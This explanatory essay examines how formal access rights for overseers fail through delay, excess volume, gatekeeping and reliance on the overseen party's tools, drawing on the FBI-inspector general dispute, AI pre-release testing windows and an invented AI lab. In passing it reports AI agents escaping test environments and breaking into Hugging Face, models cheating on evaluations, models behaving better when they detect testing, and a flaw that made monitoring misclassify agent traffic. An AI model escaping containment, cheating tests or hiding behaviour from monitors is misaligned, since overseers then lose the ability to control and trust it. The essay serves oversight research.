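# How formal access rights fail in practice: delay, volume, gatekeeping and dependence on the overseen organisation's own tools

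## How an access right can be honoured and still fail

People who do dangerous or consequential work often have to let an outsider examine it, such as a mine inspector, a financial auditor, an aviation regulator or an inspector general. This overseer, a person or body that must judge the work, usually holds an access right, which is a written entitlement to see documents, systems, models or staff. The overseen organisation, which does the work, can break that right by refusing access. It can also comply with every word of the right while the overseer learns too little, or learns enough only after the decision has gone ahead. Inspectors in older industries know this problem well. It became pressing in artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, committed to let outside evaluators work inside their firms, as Charnock,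 Williams and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

### An invented lab and its safety authority

In this invented example, several governments jointly run an AI lab. Its charter creates a safety authority inside the lab, with a right of access to "all models, training runs and staff". The lab must give notice before any large training run, and the authority then has 30 days to object. If it does not object, the run starts. On day 0 the lab gives notice of a run that should produce a much stronger model than its current one. The authority has heard that the current model sometimes tried to get out of its test environment and that the lab trained it to stop. It wants to know whether that training worked before the lab uses the same method on a larger scale.

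A current proposal also includes a 30-day period. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body that would test voluntarily submitted models up to 30 days before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

A reader needs a few terms from AI testing to follow the authority's request. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model over weeks or months, and developers save versions at intervals, called checkpoints. A tester can compare an early checkpoint with a late one to see when a behaviour appeared or went away. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, others test for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's safety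 procedures. The evaluation harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and scores the result. Changing the harness's time limit or scoring rule can change the score even when the model is unchanged.

Developers run most evaluations themselves, but outside evaluators include METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR as a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, including alarming ones such as cyberattacks. Governments also cooperate on test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union. Outsiders have mostly tested checkpoints through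 an online interface, without seeing the systems around the model. Until recently they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Access at that stage would not help the invented authority, because its question concerns a model that does not exist yet.

### One request in seven steps

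Nobody in the example refuses anything, but seven steps lie between the authority's right of access and a useful objection: knowing what exists, asking for it, retrieving it, reviewing it before handover, delivering it, analysing it, and making a finding before the decision.

The authority can ask only for what it knows exists. Its right covers all training runs, but the lab's register lists only those above a certain size. The escape attempts grew worse in one small run, which an engineer filed under "debugging". Real systems also contain things an outsider would not know to ask about. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in March 2026, it found that a change to a single software setting made the monitoring system misclassify agent traffic, which was then much less likely to be checked. According to Charnock and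 colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

On day 3 the authority requests early and late checkpoints and "evaluation results on escape attempts". The team that ran most of these tests files them as "containment checks", so an honest search misses them. A request for everything on containment would return them, along with several thousand files about server-room locks. A precise request also has a drawback, because it reveals to the lab what the authority plans to test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as test sets they withhold from developers.

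Finding the material then takes until day 10. The early checkpoints are in archive storage, a routine clean-up has deleted two of them, and the only engineer who understands the logs is busy preparing the run that the authority may object to.

The lab then reviews the material it has found before handing it over, which adds eight days. This pre-production review ("production" is the legal term for handing over requested material) has legitimate uses. Lawyers check for personal data, and security staff check for details that would help a thief. In a joint lab, each member government may also want to check for its own secrets.

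On day 18 the authority receives checkpoints and logs but no harness, because it never explicitly asked for one. It can run the model but cannot reproduce any scores until the harness arrives on day 23. Production time, measured from request to usable delivery, is therefore 20 days, although the lab could truthfully report 15 by counting only to the first delivery.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate that summer, but they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers also could not query the model, although METR had already urged that investigators of such incidents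 be able to run the models involved.

The authority takes two weeks to analyse what the lab sent, and would take longer if the lab had sent more. Another difficulty, peculiar to AI, is "evaluation awareness", which Apollo Research (2026) describes as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt, for instance by behaving more safely under test. Even with the right checkpoint and a working harness, a clean result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

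On day 37, a week after the run began, the authority finds that the fix worked on short tasks but failed on long ones.

Had the same material arrived complete within two days, the authority would have finished on day 19, leaving eleven days for a second request. Second requests are important because the first answer usually shows what the authority should have asked. The researchers visited OpenAI for two days and returned twice, for six days in all. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in The Indian Express, said that their view of the incident changed in big ways over that time, and that they understood some large points, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day.

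### What makes an access right effective

An access right is effective when it gives the overseer evidence that is complete enough for the judgement they have to make, in a form they can check, while the decision can still be changed.

Access can be "complete enough" without including everything. The authority has no use for the files on server-room locks, but it needs the small run under "debugging", because that run would have changed its judgement. What counts as enough depends on the question, which is one reason general phrases in a charter settle so little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires adequate access, information and time for qualified outside evaluators. Yet an earlier paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,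 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), observes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. An evaluator relying on the code still has to negotiate for each checkpoint.

Checking requires more than a score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that where test results decide whether a system goes into use, the test suites, pass thresholds and grading logic are part of the evidence and must be open to audit. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions to ask of this material: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? In the invented lab, the claim is that the model no longer tries to escape. The lab tested it on tasks of a few minutes but plans to let the next model work for days, so an accurate score could still fail to support the claim.

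Evidence can arrive too late to stop the run, but early evidence can become outdated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system. Even a timely finding does not help if nobody has to act on it. Apollo Research writes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the promises of September 2026 "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

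Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem in its title. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published the article in September, after the companies had made their commitments, and it addresses how to make the results useful. A lab that grants outsiders access can truthfully say so, but the public may take this to mean that the outsiders found the lab safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Partly for this reason, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to disclose the nature of their access along with their findings.

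### Refusal and the four quieter failures

Refusal is comparatively easy to deal with. It has a date and an author, and the overseer can appeal, go to court or tell the public. In the failures that concern safety authorities here, the overseer can't identify a moment when access was refused.

Delay means that evidence arrives too late to matter. The US Justice Department's inspector general and the FBI, for example, had a long dispute over slow access to records. Volume becomes a problem when the overseen organisation delivers more than the overseer can read. Gatekeeping means that management controls the channel, for instance by reviewing records before handing them over or by appointing a liaison to pass on the overseer's requests. Dependence means that the overseer relies on the overseen organisation's own people or tools to do the checking, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing's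 employees. The invented authority suffered from delay, but it also depended on the lab's harness and register of runs. These failures tend to occur together, and a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, a lab under pressure to deliver quickly may send everything unsorted.

An imbalance of information underlies all four failures. The overseen organisation knows what exists, or can find out. It also holds the material and loses little by being slow. In the example, each day of retrieval takes some of an engineer's time at the lab and uses up a thirtieth of the authority's window. Because delay mostly hurts the authority, an engineer who puts its request second in the queue is behaving sensibly. Evaluators of real AI companies face what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic". Access to non-public information typically rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and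 developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An organisation may hold a fact without recognising its significance. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report that by 26 May 2026 OpenAI's models had reached the open internet from a supposedly closed test environment, and that an internal team noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Had an overseer asked senior management in June whether anything serious had happened, it might have received an honest answer that was wrong. Access to the team that saw the signals might have prevented this error, but access to managers and their summaries would not have.

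### Innocent explanations, and how to test them

All of this can happen without bad faith. A 2024 US government report, NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, lists trade secrets, the controls that prevent misuse of AI systems, and the privacy of people in the data as things that outside access can put at risk. Lawyers also have reason for caution, because a lab that lets outsiders write down its weaknesses may have to produce those notes in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a data breach. Preparing access also takes time from engineers, security staff and managers. Even the liaison can be helpful, since one person who knows whom to ask can save everybody days.

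An overseer on day 18 cannot see motives. It can look for facts that fit one explanation better than another.

| Explanation for late or missing material | Facts that support it | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | The lab names the provision and the records, and delivers the rest at once | It also holds back records that contain no personal data |
| Trade secrets | It offers a reading room or a confidentiality agreement | Contractors or investors have already seen the same material |
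| Security | The same restrictions bind the lab's own staff | Employees in similar jobs read the material at their desks |
| Busy staff | Management's own requests for similar data wait as long | Management gets such data within a day |

The comparison with management's own requests is probably the most informative, and it takes little effort if somebody records when each request came in, when retrieval ended, and what the reviewers removed and why. One late delivery shows little, but if unfavourable material repeatedly arrives late while harmless material arrives on time, workload becomes a hard explanation to believe. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give a specific reason when they deny an evaluator's request, and an overseer can at least test a stated reason.

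Even with such tests, an overseer may have good grounds to trust a lab but cannot yet rule out having been misled. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits by how far the auditor depends on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

OpenAI set the terms of its review and confined the researchers to the single week of the attack, although the wider incident ran for two months, The Indian Express reports. It also asked the researchers back twice, shared more transcripts after they requested a fuller set, and supported publication of their report. These facts establish that the company controlled what the researchers could learn, but not why it drew the limits where it did. A wish to protect an unreleased model would explain some of the limits just as well as a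 wish to avoid embarrassment.

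## Evidence that arrives after the decision

Between 2010 and 2016, the FBI and the inspector general of the US Department of Justice argued over how quickly the inspector general could see the FBI's files and whose permission was needed. An inspector general audits and investigates a government department from within, but Congress made the post independent of the department's management. The Justice Department's inspector general oversees the FBI because the FBI is part of the department. In their letters, testimony and legal opinions, the two sides agree on most of the facts.

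### From routine access to page-by-page review

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the inspector general access to "all records" available to the department that relate to its programmes and operations. Congress added an exception for the Justice Department. The attorney general, who heads the department, may stop an audit or investigation in limited circumstances, but must give the inspector general written reasons and send Congress a copy. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Representative John Conyers, a Democrat, who had both voted for the Act, set out these rules in a letter to the department's lawyers (Grassley and Conyers, 2014).

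The inspector general took on the main responsibility for overseeing the FBI in 2001. In a legal summary attached to the letter, his office wrote that until the dispute began the FBI had never refused it a document, however sensitive, and that the two sides had settled occasional concerns quickly. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, gave Congress the example of a 2003 review of the spying by the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, in which investigators had broad access to the Bureau's files, which nobody at the Bureau screened first. Horowitz (2014), in *Obstructing Oversight*, counted at least ten major reviews in which his office had received the kinds of record that the FBI later withheld.

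In November 2009 the office began to review the department's use of the material witness law, which lets a court order the arrest of someone whose testimony matters in a criminal case and who might flee before giving it. The witness can be held for weeks or months, even if the government lacks the evidence to charge them. The department had used the law heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the inspector general wanted to know whether officials had violated the detainees' civil rights. Prosecutors had wanted most of these witnesses to testify before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. The files therefore contained much grand jury material, which the law protects.

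Between February and September 2010 the department's National Security Division and three US attorneys' offices handed over their grand jury material. In August the inspector general asked the FBI for its files on the first of 13 witnesses. In October the FBI's lawyers replied that the secrecy rules prohibited them from sharing grand jury material with him. They also claimed a right to withhold other information, including wiretaps, credit reports, medical records and the identities of sources. To avoid releasing any of it, they insisted on reading every requested case file and e-mail page by page before handing it over. Every other part of the department that received a request in this review gave full access.

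The inspector general could overcome objections from the FBI's lawyers only by appealing to the Justice Department's leaders. In late 2011 Attorney General Eric Holder and his deputy, James Cole, ordered the release of sensitive material over the FBI's objections, on the finding that the inspector general's reviews would help them run the department. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice?* (2014), the transcript of a hearing that September, Conyers counted at least half a dozen such interventions and praised both men for them. Horowitz agreed that they had helped, but he objected to having to take each dispute to the department's leaders before he could read anything, and said a future attorney general might be less willing to intervene.

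Grassley and Conyers also noticed that the department could hold up the review indefinitely, without reporting anything to Congress, by leaving a request unanswered. Under the 1978 Act, the attorney general would have had to explain himself to Congress only if he had formally blocked the review. Horowitz testified that Holder had never used the formal procedure during his tenure.

### What the wait did to the reviews

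The office published its report on material witnesses in September 2014, nearly five years after starting work. Horowitz told the House Judiciary Committee that the office had needed almost a year to get everything it had asked for. Doug Collins, a committee member, said that according to the report the FBI's redactions had left the documents of little use and the review had come to a standstill. By Horowitz's count, the access dispute accounts for about one of the five years. The review also had to cover cases from 2000 to 2012.

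According to a summary by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the office evaluated the cases of about 112 witnesses, studied 12 of them in depth, and did not find enough evidence to conclude that the department had misused the law. It did find that the department had sometimes broken a rule requiring reports to the court every two weeks to justify keeping a witness in detention. The department's records showed no detentions of material witnesses in international terrorism cases from 2004 to 2012, so even a report in 2011 would have come long after the practice had stopped. The former detainees and the officials suspected of abusing the law waited longer for an answer, but it is hard to name a decision that an earlier report would have changed. The case is therefore better evidence of how delay builds up than of the harm it does.

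Other reviews had a more obvious deadline. Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, listed nine reviews and investigations in which his office had struggled to get records. Two were about FBI employees who alleged retaliation for whistleblowing, and a result that comes months late may be worth much less to them. One examined how government agencies had shared information before the Boston Marathon bombing, and its lessons would presumably be more useful if they came before another attack. The others dealt with national security letters (FBI demands for records), the firearms investigation known as Operation Fast and Furious, sexual harassment within the department, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of informants and subpoenas. The office eventually received the records in every case, after delays that sometimes lasted months.

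Horowitz also told the committee that people under investigation often retired or moved to another job before his office could finish. Representative Darrell Issa, who had raised the point, said the inspector general's powers covered only current employees. If he was right, the inspector general loses those powers over an official who leaves during a long wait for documents, even if the documents arrive later. But Horowitz gave no figures or names, and some of these people would have left before even a prompt investigation ended.

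The Department of Commerce denied its inspector general access to records he needed for an audit, because its lawyers feared that sharing them might break another law. He never received the records and could not complete the audit, according to a letter from the council of federal inspectors general that Horowitz attached to his testimony.

### The FBI's reply

*Inspector General Access* (2015), a U.S. Department of Justice statement for a Senate hearing, described two sets of laws in tension. Congress had promised inspectors general "all records", but it had also restricted who may see wiretap recordings, grand jury material and certain consumer credit information, and had made some disclosures a crime. The 1978 Act mentioned none of these restrictions. An FBI lawyer therefore risked committing an offence by releasing a grand jury transcript too readily, but would have drawn a complaint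 from the inspector general by holding it for another month.

Kevin Perkins, the FBI's associate deputy director, told the same hearing that the question had come up in 2010 because the FBI's lawyers began to ask, as investigations and document requests multiplied, whether it was complying with the law (The Washington Times, 2015). The department also disputed that any harm had resulted, saying it knew of no occasion when the inspector general had asked for material in the three protected categories and not received it. Over the previous year, the FBI had given his office nearly 400,000 pages of documents and 136,000 e-mails in response to 118 requests, and had assigned almost a dozen people to the work.

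Several facts are hard to reconcile with the legal explanation. Before 2010 the FBI handed over the same kinds of record under the same secrecy laws, and other parts of the department continued to do so afterwards. Horowitz understood that the Office of Professional Responsibility, an internal body that investigates the department's lawyers and answers to its leadership, still received grand jury and wiretap material without objection. He presumed that his own office was treated differently because it was independent. He also had trouble getting organisation charts, which the secrecy laws cannot explain. At the Senate hearing, neither Perkins nor his colleague from the deputy attorney general's office could recall an inspector general improperly releasing sensitive information.

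Still, the FBI's lawyers may have been sincere. A long habit of sharing records doesn't prove that the sharing was lawful, and the department's own legal office later accepted much of their argument. Horowitz pointed out that the objections came shortly after critical reports by his office, including one in January 2010 which found that FBI staff had improperly sought journalists' telephone records. Such a report could make an agency resent its inspector general, but it could equally make its lawyers nervous about breaking rules on sensitive records. Horowitz declined to guess at the motive and told the committee he was not suggesting malice.

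The legal doubt concerned three protected categories, which in the department's experience had made up a very small minority of what the inspector general asked for. But the FBI's lawyers had to read every page to find the protected ones, which slowed the whole delivery. The same thing could happen at an AI lab whose lawyers want to remove a few trade secrets from several thousand test logs.

### Faster delivery, with redactions

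In May 2014 Cole asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes the department's formal legal opinions, to settle the question. The office took 14 months to answer. Congress lost patience in the meantime and, in December 2014, barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access. Access then improved almost everywhere in the department. Government Executive's *Justice Watchdog Continues to Clash with FBI Over Access to Documents* reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration soon produced overdue material for two reviews. But the FBI kept to its legal position, and Horowitz had to notify Congress of four late or incomplete deliveries.

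The U.S. Department of Justice legal office's opinion of 20 July 2015, *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*, concluded that the 1978 Act did not override the laws protecting wiretap, credit and grand jury material. Officials could share this material for "many, but not all" of the inspector general's reviews. A review connected with criminal law enforcement would usually qualify, but a financial audit would not. FBI employees could release wiretap and credit material directly if the review qualified, but a prosecutor had to make that decision for grand jury material. Horowitz objected that in each case employees of the department he oversaw would decide whether he could see its records. He also cited preliminary research that had found over 1,000 laws restricting disclosure, and said an agency might now invoke any of them against its inspector general.

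A week later the deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updated Procedures Regarding Document Requests from the Office of the Inspector General* (2015). She called the requests a matter of the highest priority and told officials to hand over the protected material "without delay" once they had verified that the inspector general could have it. She set no general time limit for this verification, at least in the passages on wiretap and credit records, so the instruction could speed up the handover while verification stayed as slow as before.

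Deliveries had become faster by the hearing of 5 August 2015. The FBI had moved the work of answering requests to its Inspection Division, and the department said that documents had since consistently arrived before the requested deadlines. Horowitz acknowledged the improvement but said that his office was receiving redacted documents, according to The Washington Times. According to The Intercept, he told the senators that just the day before, his office had received redacted records for a review of how the FBI used its power to collect telephone records in bulk.

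Both accounts can be accurate because they are based on different measures. If the overseen organisation measures the time to first delivery, a redacted file counts as delivered. The overseer still has to work out whether the missing lines matter, challenge the redaction, and wait for a decision. One of the four requests that Horowitz had reported to Congress was also only partly fulfilled. His office had received all the e-mails it wanted, but the FBI was still working through 1,325 attachments.

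Congress ended the legal argument in stages. It first passed another funding rule, and the U.S. Department of Justice's legal office concluded in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) that officials had to disregard the three secrecy laws when answering the inspector general, though only until the end of the fiscal year. In December, Congress made a permanent change with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which gave inspectors general "timely access" to all records regardless of any other law, unless that law expressly names them and limits their access. The Act also requires them to tell Congress when an agency significantly delays access, and to include the agency's justification. Chuck Grassley's office said the Act reversed the 2015 opinion, which several agencies had cited when withholding or delaying records.

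This statute came more than six years after the first request for FBI files in August 2010, and Congress still did not define "timely" as a number of days. It set a 15-day limit only for the attorney general's rulings on requests for grand jury material from another department's inspector general. The Justice Department's own inspector general does not need such a ruling to get grand jury material.

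### Why one slow answer delays the next

The dispute over organisation charts best shows how delay accumulates, though it was the smallest part of the quarrel. During an audit of the FBI's work on cybercrime, a witness was ready to hand Horowitz's staff his organisation chart, but the FBI's rules required its lawyers to see it first, which took weeks. Around the same time, the Drug Enforcement Administration sent a chart with the names whited out. When the auditors explained that they needed the names to decide whom to interview, they got an unofficial substitute, and Horowitz had to appeal to the head of the agency for the official one.

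An auditor uses a chart to choose witnesses, and the witnesses mention documents. Horowitz said his staff sometimes learned from witnesses about records the FBI had failed to produce. Those records lead to further questions and witnesses. An auditor who waits three weeks for the chart cannot use that time to ask about the documents, because nobody has mentioned them yet. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a similar experience during their six days at OpenAI.

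A simple formula gives the number of times an overseer can ask, learn and ask again before a decision. Let W be the number of working days until the decision, d the production time, and a the time the overseer needs to analyse what arrives. One round of asking and learning takes d + a days. The number of complete rounds is therefore

rounds = floor(W / (d + a))

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, since half a round yields no answer. Take an overseer with 15 working days who needs two days to analyse each delivery. If the lab takes five days to produce material, each round lasts seven days and the overseer completes two. If the lab takes one day, each round lasts three days and the overseer completes five.

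| Production time (working days) | Complete rounds in 15 working days, with 2 days of analysis each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 |

The rounding produces abrupt losses. When production time slips from five days to six, a change a manager at the lab would hardly notice, the overseer gets one round instead of two. Hiring more analysts may not give an overseer with a slow supplier any more rounds before the decision. If production takes five days, cutting analysis from two days to one still leaves the overseer with two rounds, whereas if production takes one day, the same cut raises the number from five to seven. The safety authority in the invented joint lab completed no rounds before the training run began.

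In real investigations, production times vary from one request to the next, and the overseer needs some of the window to write up its conclusions. If the write-up takes three of the 15 days, a five-day production time leaves time for one round instead of two. An overseer can send several requests at once, and should do so for everything it already knows it needs. But it cannot yet ask the questions that depend on the first answers, and if it requests everything to cover them, it may get more than it can read.

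### How long outside testers get

AI developers often invite outsiders to test a model before its release, and the testing window runs from the day the testers get access to the day of release. Developers mention some of these windows in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its testing, and testers mention others in their own reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects quotations from both. Any single figure from the list deserves some caution, because an AI model did the research and miclchen, who checked and corrected parts of it, advises readers to consult the originals.

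The table shows a selection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. A dash marks a figure that miclchen does not give.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Days of access or testing | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI), April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 28 |
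| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI), November 2025 | METR | two weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – |

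The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report, and they agree if the card counts working days. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that it had received access four weeks before release, which confirms the longest window in the table. The last column can overstate the access a developer gave, because access that begins a week before release does not necessarily last a week, and the testers may have received an early version that differs from the public one.

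These rows do not establish that testers have been getting less time, even though OpenAI gave testers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before that model's release. The list contains only the periods that somebody chose to disclose, and many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. It also mixes different kinds of work, and a team that probes a model for weaknesses by hand may need a different amount of time from one that runs it through long tasks. The latest row dates from April 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

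The third appendix of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same figure as often necessary when the system is substantially new. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the model's release, but its testing took only three weeks, and miclchen could not establish whether its access lasted until the release. AISI had at most five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and it had three with Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them business days.

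If a tester waits one day for the lab to answer a question or fix a fault, and needs two days to run and read each set of tests, it can complete six rounds in 20 business days but only one in three or five days. With only one round, it can report what it found but cannot follow up on odd results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model cheated on tasks so much that METR could not put a number on its abilities, according to R&D World. After a result like that, a tester would want at least one more round to find out what the model can do when it doesn't cheat.

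Apollo Research had too little time for even one proper round of testing on Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic recorded this in its system card, so readers at least know that an assessment is missing. Another tester under the same pressure could have run whatever tests it had ready and published a reassuring result.

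### Late models and competition

Developers can reasonably defend short testing windows because they often finish a model shortly before release, and waiting another month may lose them customers to a rival. Nothing in the published testing periods suggests that a developer shortened a window to hide something. Anthropic openly described the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and a company that wanted to keep outsiders away could have declined to invite them.

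The answer explains a good deal, but developers have more choice than it implies. OpenAI let testers work on successive versions of GPT-4o while it was still training the model and adding safeguards. A result from an early version may not hold for the finished one, but testers could build and debug their experiments on the early version and then repeat them on the final one. They would then do much of the slow work before the testing window opens. Apollo might have been able to assess Claude Opus 4.6 if it had known some weeks earlier which experiments it would need.

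A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners, on 26 June 2026, and said in the system card that it was continuing to test the safeguards during this preview. A staged release gives testers a chance to influence the later decision to open the model to everybody. OpenAI called the time before general availability its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but that description covers both human testers and large-scale automated tests, so it cannot be compared with the days in the table.

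The reason for a short testing window does not affect the strength of the finding. Three working days allow the same number of rounds whether a competitor's launch set the date or a manager wanted to avoid awkward questions. The inspector general's work on material witnesses also stalled, although he accused nobody of malice. Motive matters when an overseer decides what to do next, because a lab that is short of time may agree to share earlier versions, while one that benefits from the delay may need a penalty. To judge how far to trust a test result, readers need to know how long the testers had, and for many models nobody has published that.

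Some questions would remain open even after 20 business days. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considers what it would mean if a later model misbehaved much less under test. The developer may have trained the misbehaviour away, or the model may have learned to hide it from the monitoring system. METR thinks testers cannot tell which in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had already noted in its report on GPT-5 that a model can pose serious risks before public release, and that developers would ideally assess those risks before or during training.

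## More material than the overseer can read

An overseer that fears it won't have time for a second request can ask for everything in the first. Reading all that material can then take as much time as the overseer saved by not asking twice.

### How complete disclosure can hide a fact

An overseer can read only a roughly fixed amount before a decision, because its staff and time are limited. If its staff are already reading as fast as they can and the delivery grows tenfold, the share they read falls to a tenth of what it was. The overseen organisation's employees can often say which ten pages matter because they wrote the files and work with them, whereas the overseer has to read the files to find out.

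When an organisation sends its overseer more material than the overseer can read, the correspondence will still show full cooperation. The Justice Department, for example, defended the FBI by citing how many pages and e-mails it had sent to the inspector general. Those totals measure the FBI's effort, not how much the inspector general could learn from the material. Volume can also shift the blame, because if something goes wrong later, the organisation can truthfully reply that the overseer had the document. Sometimes the relevant fact isn't on any single page, as with the certification papers for Boeing's 737 MAX, which described one flight-control system in fragments.

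An organisation can give an overseer too much to read without meaning to hide anything. A lawyer who fears a penalty for leaving out one relevant page has good reason to send ten thousand irrelevant ones. An engineer can copy a whole directory in a minute but might need a week to sort it. Overseers also add to the volume when they word a request broadly for fear of missing something.

### Why senders have little reason to sort

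Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) what happens when senders don't have to sort the information they submit. The paper looks at how American agencies write regulations, in particular the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. Companies, trade associations and public-interest groups all send the agency comments. Wagner uses the term "information capture" when a participant gains control over the outcome by sending far more, or far more complicated, information than it needs to make its point. Such a participant can wear its opponents down until they give up, without having to persuade them.

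Most of the incentives she identifies encourage participants to submit more. They can send as much as they like and pay nothing towards the cost of processing it, while the agency must by law consider all of it. Court rulings encourage them to err towards putting too much on the record, and a company can back its submissions with a credible threat to sue. As the issues multiply and become more technical, groups with little money drop out. Those groups would have challenged weak claims and drawn attention to the important points, so the agency loses their help as the amount it has to read grows.

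Older theories of regulatory capture depended on officials who could be tempted by a donation or a future job. Information capture also works on officials who resist such temptations, and Wagner thinks it can happen even if the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anybody. She blames "filter failure", a phrase she took from a speech by Clay Shirky and uses to mean that the law does not make senders process their material before passing it on. By contrast, appeal courts limit the length of briefs and even the size of the type, and trial judges may exclude relevant evidence that would waste time.

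Wagner's legal argument is about parties who compete to influence a rule, so parts of it do not fit a safety authority inside a lab. The authority has no duty to consider every file, and it can ask its own questions. But it may be worse off in that no rival company or campaign group also reads the lab's logs. Her point about effort applies directly, because the lab can send another hundred thousand pages with almost no work, while the authority needs as long to read each new page as the last.

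In US federal lawsuits, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the party handing over documents do some of the sorting. It must normally either provide them as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the other side's requests. However, the rule does not cap the quantity, and the first option helps little if the usual order means nothing to an outsider. A lab might, for example, ordinarily keep a million log files in the order its servers wrote them.

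### Iraq's weapons declaration

In November 2002 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. The declaration had reached New York by 9 December. Scoop's *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some* (2002) gave its length as 12,000 pages. Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration* listed 11,807 pages, at least 4,000 of them in Arabic, and several CD-ROMs.

Hans Blix, who led the UN commission that inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council to expect a very preliminary assessment by 19 December. Reading Iraq's whole declaration in the ten days available would have meant nearly 1,200 pages a day. At the same time, Blix was building up his team in Baghdad, which grew from 11 inspectors to more than 90 in about three weeks (Blix, 2002, *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*). His staff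 set priorities, beginning with a main part of about 3,000 pages, much of which needed translation (UN News, 2002, *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration*).

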